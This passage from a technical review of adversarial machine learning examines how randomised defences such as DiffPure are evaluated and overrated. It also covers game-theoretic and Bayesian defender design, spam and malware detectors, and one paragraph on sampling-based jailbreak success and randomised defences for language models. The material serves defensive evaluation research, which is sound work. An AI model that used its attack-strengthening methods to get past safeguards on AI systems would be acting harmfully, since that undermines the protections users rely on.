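*DRIFT* (2025) measured this effect on its own defence. Increasing the draws per step from five to twenty lowered the measured accuracy by 5.82 percentage points when each colour value could change by up to 1/255, and by about 19 points when the limit was 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from ten to twenty draws accounted for 6.34 of those points, so twenty was probably not enough. Yet among recent papers, *NADD* (2026) tests its defence with twenty draws and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* with five.

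The latter reports 76.10% accuracy after 100 attack steps and treats the steady decline in accuracy with more steps as a sign that the gradients are informative. But attacks computed on an ordinary stand-in network lowered accuracy further than the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. This means AutoAttack's search probably got stuck, by the check that Gilmer and colleagues suggest.

Averaging is not enough if the rest of the attack is weak. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner re-examined a defence that applies a random series of image transformations in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022). The defence's designers had approximated the gradients of these transformations with small neural networks. On a version with only differentiable transformations, an attack using that approximation left 65.28% accuracy, while one using exact gradients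 left 26.06%. The team then tuned a defence of the same type to be as robust as possible and attacked it. The table shows its accuracy in per cent on small colour photographs and on a set of larger photographs with ten labels.

| Attack | Small photographs | Larger photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12 | 89.04 |
| AutoAttack, averaged over draws | 61.13 | 85.46 |
| Standard Expectation over Transformation | 33.83 | 70.79 |
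| Improved loss and search | 29.91 | 6.34 |

Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the lower variance of their attack's gradients. On the larger photographs, a tester who used only the standard attack would have overstated accuracy by at least 64 points.

A test can also overstate an attack's success. If a defence classifies an altered image correctly 98% of the time, and a tester counts it as fooled after any failure in 50 independent runs, the defence has only a 36% chance of passing. *Stochastic Security* (2020) therefore calls for averaging over enough random draws before declaring success. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) separates the search for an attack from the measurement of its success. When it retested images from an earlier attack this way, accuracy was substantially higher than originally reported.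 For one defence, retesting took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation.

### The dispute over diffusion models

The hardest cases are defences that add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. DiffPure is the best known. The table gives accuracies on small colour photographs from several studies of these defences, including Yuezhang and Wei's *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

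| Attack | Earlier studies (%) | Yuezhang and Wei (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's original test; plain gradient attack | 70.64 | 71.9 |
| Gradient averaged over draws | 46.84 and 45.83 | 59.3 |
| Attacker knows the draw | 16.8 | 23.7 |

The 45.83% figure comes from *ADBM* (2024), which calculated full gradients through the diffusion model. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found that DiffPure performed worse than its designers had claimed when attacked with exact gradients and averaging.

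Yuezhang and Wei regard the 23.7% as the genuine robustness. They attribute the rest to gradient masking, in which a defence hides the direction of the best attack without removing the weakness. They argue that an averaged attack is a transfer attack, because it is optimised against the average system but applied to a single draw. The best changes for two draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and the averaged attack correlated at 0.17 with the best change for a given draw.

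However, an attacker who knows the draw has an easier problem than one who does not. The difference between their best possible results is the value of perfect information about the draw, and no improvement in the search can reduce it. If the attacker cannot predict the draw, some of the gap between 23.7% and 59.3% may be real protection. Some of it probably comes from weak attacks, since other studies reached about 46% by averaging. The low correlations show that the draw matters a great deal, but not how much of the gap each cause explains.

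Average accuracy is more relevant to an attacker with one attempt, and worst-case accuracy to one who can keep trying. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker diffusion defence and found an average accuracy of 28.1% over the later steps, with a worst-case estimate of 14.1%.

### When randomness helps the defender

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) argues that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier performs better. The paper's randomised classifier was 55% accurate under attack on small colour photographs, compared with 42% for a network trained on adversarial examples. But *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) points out that later attacks showed such random mixtures of classifiers were more vulnerable than their designers had claimed.

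Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that a random mixture has a lower error rate under attack than its members do on average exactly when, for some inputs, the attacker can fool several members separately but not all of them with the same change. The two models meet this condition at a budget of 1.1 but not at 1.5, where one change fools both. To beat its best member as well, the mixture must gain more from those inputs than it loses by sometimes using worse members.

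With only two labels, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the mixture. Suppose the mixture calls an input malicious with probability $q(x)$. A deterministic classifier can flag every input for which $q(x)$ exceeds a fixed threshold between 0 and 1. The mixture's error rate under attack equals the average error rate of these threshold classifiers, so at least one of them is no worse. In the example, a filter that flags an input whenever either model does stops every attack at a budget of 1.1, while choosing between the models with a fair coin stops half. The filter may block more legitimate inputs, in which case a higher threshold could be better. Pinot and colleagues reached a different conclusion partly because their attacker is also penalised for changing the input. The result does not help a designer who can use only certain models. In one example by Gnecco Heredia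 and colleagues, the best linear classifier errs in one-third of cases under attack, but a mixture of two errs in a quarter.

With more than two labels, randomness can be useful even if the designer can use any classifier. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) construct examples in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*. A simple one has three equally common images with different labels. The attacker can turn any two of them into the same picture, but not all three. A deterministic classifier must give each shared picture one label, so it can protect at most one of the three images, and the attacker succeeds in at least two-thirds of cases. A classifier that chooses between the two possible labels with equal probability reduces this to one half.

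The members must also disagree often enough. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, model two classifiers that disagree on a fraction $\Delta$ of inputs. Choosing between them at random lowers a targeted attack's success probability from 1 to $1-\Delta/2$, which is still 95% if they disagree on a tenth of inputs. Accurate classifiers seldom disagree on more than that. Random preprocessing has a similar problem, because the defender usually trains the classifier to give the same answer after every transformation, so an attack that works after one tends to work after the others. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* finds that most such defences have too little randomness to stop even standard gradient attacks.

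Repeated attempts can reverse the benefit of randomness. If a defence withstands an attack with probability $p$ on each independent draw, it withstands $N$ attempts with probability $p^N$. At $p=0.95$, it withstands 20 attempts only 36% of the time. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) recommend fixing the random draws in advance, so that repeating an input gains the attacker nothing. They found that deterministic versions of two defences were about as robust as the originals. DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with fixed noise and 88% with random noise. They take this as evidence that most of its robustness does not depend on randomness. Their attack was probably too weak, since Yuezhang and Wei found only 23.7% accuracy with all the draws fixed.

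Randomised defences are easier to justify against attackers who can only send queries. An attacker who averages ten answers at each of 1,000 steps needs 10,000 queries. In slides on preprocessing defences, Gao accepts that these defences make black-box attacks harder, although they fail against white-box ones. In tests reported in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), attacks that average repeated answers still succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier randomised defence and 70% against two others. The paper reports better results for its own method, which randomly rescales the scores that users see. Rescaling by a positive factor never changes the predicted label, so this method protects only against attackers who rely on the scores.

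### Averages over inputs and outputs

A universal perturbation is a single change $\delta$ that an attacker can add to many different inputs. The expectation is then over the inputs:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le B}\ \mathbb E_{x}\big[g(x+\delta;\theta)\big].$$

Such a change may not survive rotation or new lighting, and in preliminary experiments by Athalye and colleagues it often did not. An attacker who needs a change to work across inputs and also survive transformations averages over inputs and transformations together. Other researchers did this to design a printed patch that causes a chosen error in any scene.

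Language models usually sample their answers, so the same input can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. If $u(o)$ is the value of output $o$ to the attacker, the value of an input is the expectation $\mathbb E_o[u(o)]$ over the model's possible outputs. The value of one sampled answer is a poor estimate of this average. An input that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time will usually produce none in a single test, but it has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 100 independent samples.

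Randomised defences make these measurements even harder. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a strong white-box attack reduced robustness to almost zero for most of the deterministic defences tested. Defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the input kept more than 60% robustness under the same attack, although the paper says their true robustness is probably low. It recommends using certificates alongside attacks, because a failed attack on a randomised defence gives only a loose upper limit on the defence's robustness.

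## How defenders use the attacker's problem

Defenders solve the attacker's problem to test finished systems. They also build it into training so that the attacker can gain less from the finished system.

### Reading a security evaluation curve

A security evaluation curve plots a system's performance against the attacker's budget. The tester computes the best attack at each of several budgets and records how much malicious input the system still catches. The result at zero budget is the ordinary test result. Since a larger budget cannot hurt an optimal attacker, a rise in the curve means that the search failed to find the best attack.

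Biggio and colleagues describe such a test for a designer choosing between two kinds of linear spam filter and between sets of words to use as features. The simulated spammer knows the weights and may insert or misspell up to $n_{\max}$ words per message. Every change counts equally toward this limit, so the best attack makes the $n_{\max}$ changes that lower the score most. Repeating this for larger values of $n_{\max}$ gives the curve.

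The curves of two systems can cross, so the more accurate system may be the worse choice under attack. Biggio and Roli illustrate this with two hypothetical classifiers. As a separate example, suppose Filter A catches 98% of spam and Filter B catches 95%, with equally few false positives. Every message they catch scores 3 above the threshold. In Filter A, the two most innocent words lower the score by 2 and 1. In Filter B, each of the ten most innocent words lowers it by 0.5.

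| Words the spammer may add | Spam caught by Filter A (%) | Spam caught by Filter B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98 | 95 |
| 2 to 5 | 0 | 95 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

Real curves fall more gradually because messages exceed the threshold by different amounts. Which filter is better depends on the budget, but a designer who looks only at the first row would pick A.

It also depends on how many spammers bother to disguise their messages. Biggio and colleagues model the malicious inputs as a mixture. If a share $a$ of them is manipulated, their distribution is

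$$p(x)=a\,p_{\text{attack}}(x)+(1-a)\,p_{\text{original}}(x).$$

If $a$ is the share of spam messages that are disguised, their spam test sets $a=1$. In the example, where spammers disguise a message by adding three words, Filter A catches $98(1-a)$% of spam and Filter B catches 95% for any $a$. Filter A catches more spam only if spammers disguise fewer than about 3% of their messages.

For poisoning, the tester has to retrain the system for every point on the curve.

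### How much the simulated attacker should know

Testers usually start by assuming that the attacker knows everything about the system, both to measure the worst case and to avoid relying on secrecy for protection ("security by obscurity"). Biggio and colleagues advise designers to make only minimal, realistic assumptions about what an attacker cannot find out. In the tests on PDF detectors, attacks that used surrogate models trained on 100 files worked almost as well as attacks with full knowledge, so hiding the detectors' weights would have protected them very little.

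Some kinds of knowledge are redundant once the attacker has others. For example, a spammer who knows a linear filter's features, weights and threshold can compute the best attack without seeing the training data or how the filter classifies test messages.

In a limited-knowledge test, the tester computes a second curve using a surrogate. The gap between the curves estimates how much of the system's protection depends on secrecy. Suppose a spammer who knows Filter B needs six words, while one with a surrogate needs twelve because half of the chosen words have no effect. Guarding the weights then forces the spammer to add six more words, and the designer can decide whether that makes guarding them worthwhile. The gap overstates the benefit of secrecy if a real attacker would hedge by planning the attack against several surrogates.

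Biggio and Roli also recommend surrogates when the real model is too complicated to attack directly. In that case the surrogate attack may be the strongest one available, and the tester should not attribute its failure to secrecy.

### Training as a leader-follower game

A curve shows where a system fails but not how to build a better one. To do that, the designer can choose the weights with the attacker's reply in mind:

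$$\min_w\ F\big(w,A'(w)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A'(w)\in\arg\max_{A'\in\Omega(A)}g(A';w).$$

Here $F$ is the designer's loss on ordinary and manipulated data together. This is a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game. The designer moves first, unlike in poisoning, because the filter is already running when spammers start adapting to it. Dalvi and colleagues took an early step towards the designer's version in 2004, when they designed a filter to account for disguised spam.

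The game becomes simpler if the attacker's gain is exactly the designer's loss. The designer then solves

$$\min_w\ \sum_i\ \max_{x'\in\Omega(x_i)}\ell\big(y_i,s_w(x')\big),$$

which is the standard form of adversarial training. In practice, the training software computes attacks on a batch of examples using the current weights, takes one training step on the attacked examples, and repeats this with the next batch.

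For a linear classifier, the dual-norm formula solves the inner problem. If the labels are 1 and −1, the loss is a decreasing function $h$ of the margin $y\,s_w(x)$, and the attacker's budget is $B$, the designer minimises

$$\sum_i h\big(y_i\,s_w(x_i)-B\,\|w\|_*\big).$$

Training now penalises large weights. If the budget limits the total change, $\|w\|_*$ is the largest absolute weight, so the penalty discourages the filter from relying on a few strong words, as Filter A does. The formula also assumes that the attacker can alter legitimate messages to look like spam. Few spammers would do that, so the penalty is probably stricter than necessary.

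### When the attacker has several best replies

If the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed, the attacker may be indifferent between attacks that do the designer very different amounts of harm. Suppose a spammer can send an advertisement or a link to a harmful page and gains equally from either. The advertisement does 1 unit of harm to the filter's users, and the link does 5. One filter lets both through. Another stops the link but makes more mistakes on ordinary mail, so its total harm is 2. An optimistic designer assumes that the spammer will send the advertisement and picks the first filter, while a pessimistic designer prepares for the link and picks the second.

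If $S(w)$ is the set of the attacker's best replies to weights $w$, the pessimistic designer solves

$$\min_w\ \max_{A'\in S(w)}F(w,A').$$

The optimistic designer replaces the maximum with a minimum. The maximum and the minimum are equal if the attacker has only one best reply, or if the attacker's gain is the designer's loss, because all best replies then do equal harm.

Brückner and Scheffer's earlier pessimistic model (2011) penalises the attacker for larger changes in a way that guarantees a single best reply. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues drop that guarantee in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024). Their attacker wants the classifier to mislabel malicious messages and chooses how often each word appears in them. A smooth function turns these frequencies into approximate word features, so the designer can use derivatives.

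The method was tested on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews from 1998 to 2014. For each dataset, training used the earliest 2,000 messages and the 1,000 most common words, and testing used messages from later years. The simulated attacker added between 5% and 25% as many malicious messages as the training set already contained.

The new classifier generally did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the emails up to 2001 and better in later years. On the reviews, it was worse or no better in 2004 and 2005 and consistently better afterwards. It beat Brückner and Scheffer's model on emails from 2003 onwards and at least matched it on reviews from 2007 onwards, though in several of those years it did so only with some amounts of simulated data. Smaller amounts, 5% or 7.5%, generally did best, but a designer in 1995 could not have known which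 amount would work best in 2005.

The results also depended heavily on where the search started. The model puts no limit on what the attacker may write. Benfield and colleagues got the most consistent results by starting from word frequencies in real messages, so the starting point partly substitutes for a feasible domain.

These experiments do not show that pessimism itself helped. The method looks for a point where three gradients are zero: the gradient of the designer's loss with respect to the weights, and the gradients of both sides' objectives with respect to the attack. The optimistic problem leads to the same three conditions, so the method cannot distinguish the most harmful best reply from the least harmful one. The improvement over the older model may come from how the new one generates data.

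### Putting probabilities on the attacker

A designer who computes the attacker's reply has to know what the attacker wants and believes. In *Adversarial Classification: An Adversarial Risk Analysis Approach*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic in security. Game theorists use Bayesian games for players who are unsure of each other's aims or information, but the usual solution still requires the players to share some assumptions about that uncertainty. Adversarial risk analysis needs only the designer's own probabilities. It works as follows:

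1. Write down the attacker's expected utility for each attack. This depends on what success and detection are worth, what the attack costs, and how likely the attacker thinks detection is.
2. Put probability distributions on the quantities in this calculation that the designer does not know.
3. Draw values from these distributions many times and find the best attack each time. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is its forecast probability.

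Suppose an attacker can choose between two disguises of equal cost. The designer thinks the attacker's estimate of the risk of detection is equally likely to lie anywhere between 10% and 50% for the first disguise, and anywhere between 30% and 70% for the second. If the designer draws the two estimates independently from these ranges, the first disguise has the lower estimated risk in 87.5% of draws. A designer who used only the midpoints, 30% and 50%, would be certain that the attacker would choose the first disguise and would be unprepared for the second.

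The designer then uses the forecast to classify what arrives. A malicious input $x'$ may have started as any of several originals $x$. Let $q(x\to x')$ be the forecast probability that the attacker turns $x$ into $x'$. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the designer flags $x'$ when

$$p(\text{mal})\sum_x q(x\to x')\,p(x\mid\text{mal})\;>\;p(\text{ben})\,p(x'\mid\text{ben}).$$

For example, suppose half of all programs are malicious. A program arrives containing a harmless-looking component, and its features match those of 30% of benign programs but only 2% of unaltered malware. Another 60% of malware would have the same features if someone added the component. A detector that ignores attacks compares 0.02 with 0.30 and lets the program through. If the designer thinks attackers would add the component 70% of the time, the detector instead compares $0.02+0.7\times0.60=0.44$ with 0.30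 and flags the program.

### Disguised malware

*Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Redondo and Ríos Insua, 2019) applies this method to programs that rewrite their own code. The paper starts with a naive Bayes detector that used 1,068 features of the program file and twelve features of its behaviour when run. Each experiment used 542 malicious and 542 benign programs, 80% of them for training. The detector was 86% accurate on the more recent of two malware collections.

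They then disguised the malware with metame, an open-source tool that replaces some machine instructions with equivalent ones, so the code looks different but the program behaves as before. Accuracy fell by about 31%.

The new detector treats each feature as present or absent and assumes that an attacker only adds features. An incoming program could therefore have come from any original that lacks some of the features now present. A program with 100 features present has $2^{100}$ possible originals, so the detector samples at most 300 of them and considers at most 20 attacks.

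Next, the software forecasts the attack on each original. Redondo and Ríos Insua give the attacker a utility of 1 if the malware gets through and 0 if the detector stops it, so the attacker chooses the disguise that seems least likely to be caught. The designer does not know the attacker's estimate of that likelihood, so the software draws it from a beta distribution (a distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1) centred on an estimate from the designer's own classifier. It repeats the draw 700 times, counts how often each disguise is the attacker's best choice, and uses these frequencies in the classification rule.

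The new detector was more accurate on disguised malware than the best version of naive Bayes. It also did better when missing a malicious program carried a penalty of 5 and blocking a benign one carried no penalty beyond the lost benefit of a correct decision. With those values, the detector should flag any program whose probability of being malicious exceeds $1/7$, instead of $1/2$.

Several details weaken this evidence. Redondo and Ríos Insua tried many settings and reported the ones that worked best, which probably makes the gain look larger than a new user would see. They give the variance of the beta distribution as 0.25, but a beta distribution with mean $r$ has a variance below $r(1-r)$, which is at most 0.25, so they cannot have run exactly the published settings. The attack model also does not match the tool, since replacing an instruction can remove a feature as well as add one.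 The attacker's utilities are fixed, so the model covers uncertainty about the attacker's beliefs but not their aims.

### Two familiar defences as special cases

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) extends the idea from classifying suspicious inputs to training. It describes the attacker by a probability distribution $p(x'\mid x,w)$ over manipulated inputs, given the original input and the model's weights. The designer can use this distribution during training or when an input arrives.

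A designer who uses it in training asks how well each set of weights predicts the labels after a random attack. With a prior $p(w)$, the posterior is

$$p(w\mid D)\propto p(w)\prod_i\mathbb E_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x_i,w)}\big[p(y_i\mid x',w)\big].$$

Now suppose the attacker always picks the input that maximises the loss $-\log p(y_i\mid x',w)$. The expectation reduces to a single term. If the designer also keeps only the most probable weights and starts from a flat prior, the result is

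$$\min_w\sum_i\max_{x'\in\Omega(x_i)}\big[-\log p(y_i\mid x',w)\big],$$

which is adversarial training. In this framework, adversarial training expresses complete certainty about what the attacker will do.

The alternative is to train normally and, when $x'$ arrives, average the prediction over the originals it might have come from. Suppose the designer uses one set of weights, considers all originals equally likely beforehand, and thinks the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The Gaussian density depends only on the distance between $x$ and $x'$, so the unknown original has a Gaussian distribution centred on $x'$. The prediction becomes

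$$p(y\mid x')=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal N(x',\sigma^2I)}\big[p(y\mid x,w)\big].$$

This is a form of randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the answers. The usual version takes a majority vote instead of averaging the probabilities, which can give a different result. Suppose there are two labels, and three noisy copies give one of them probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.57, which favours that label, but it loses the vote by two to one. The Gaussian assumption describes an attacker who changes inputs at random, whereas smoothing is useful mainly because it comes with high-probability guarantees against attackers who choose their changes deliberately.

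The table shows some results on handwritten digits with a Euclidean budget of 2. All the models were Bayesian neural networks, and the figures are the percentages of images they classified correctly.

| Defence | No attack | 50-step gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 6 |
| Adversarial training, half clean images | 87 | 14 |
| One-step attacks plus noise, half clean images | 96 | 67 |
| One-step attacks plus noise, no clean images | 84 | 58 |
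| Mixture of attack types | 97 | 70 |
| Attacks from a trained network, half clean images | 96 | 60 |
| Attacks from a trained network, no clean images | 59 | 47 |
| Averaging over possible originals | 89 | 81 |

Arce and colleagues conclude that modelling uncertainty about the attacker makes training more effective. However, their comparison with adversarial training is weak because their version used only one-step attacks, while stronger versions use many steps. Random noise greatly improved one-step training in this experiment, but the results don't show that it beats the stronger versions.

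Averaging over possible originals resisted the attack best but lost 7 points on clean images. It also requires the designer to keep the whole training set available and to calculate the probability of each possible manipulation, which is often impossible for attacks that take many steps.

### What pessimism costs

The two models in the rows without clean images trained only on attacked images. Both did worse than their counterparts trained on a half-clean mix, not only on clean images but, more surprisingly, under attack.

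Even a well-chosen worst-case defence can cost something. Let $d_W$ be the defence with the lowest worst-case loss, and let $\nu$ be the true distribution of attackers. The cost of preparing for the worst is

$$\mathbb E_{\nu}\big[F(d_W)\big]-\min_d\ \mathbb E_{\nu}\big[F(d)\big].$$

The loss from using the worst-case defence $d_W$ instead of the best defence against the actual attackers is never negative, and it is zero if the two defences are the same. If spammers can add up to five words, Filter B is the worst-case choice. Its detection rate is 3 percentage points lower than Filter A's if nobody disguises anything, but Filter A's is 95 points lower than Filter B's if everyone adds three words. This imbalance is the best argument for worst-case design, since it can be reasonable to accept a small regular loss to avoid a large one.

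Pessimism can do much more harm if it changes how the defender acts. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) studies this in simulated computer networks using reinforcement learning, in which software learns a strategy from rewards. Its experiments concern decisions during a break-in, not the training of a classifier.

Each simulated network had 50 computers. A ransomware attacker tried to control more than 80% of them, while the defender could scan computers, make them harder to attack, or restore them to a clean state. Every action except doing nothing carried a penalty, and some alerts were false alarms. One defender trained against an attacker who could see only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and the other against an attacker who could see everything the defender saw. Both trained for 3,000 games, and Galinkin and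 colleagues then tested them in 500 games against each kind of attacker.

The defender trained against the better-informed attacker earned less on average than the other defender, and an attacker with little knowledge did extremely well against it. This defender restored computers in 41.85% of its actions, compared with 33.4% for the other defender, although restoring carried the largest penalty of any action. Both defenders did well against a third attacker that followed fixed rules, which neither had faced in training.

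Part of this drop in performance probably comes from the learning process. The pessimistic defender settled on a strategy that kept its losses small instead of looking for one that could win, and training it for up to 10,000 games made its results worse. A defender with the best possible worst-case strategy might have performed better. The experiment is still relevant to designers, who have to work with the strategies their software finds.

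How pessimistic a designer should be also depends on how long the system will run before it is retrained. An attacker who knows little on the first day can learn from every message that gets through. In the email experiment by Benfield and colleagues, the classifier that expected an adaptive attacker did worse in the early years and better in the later ones. A designer who retrained every year would therefore have had less reason to use it.
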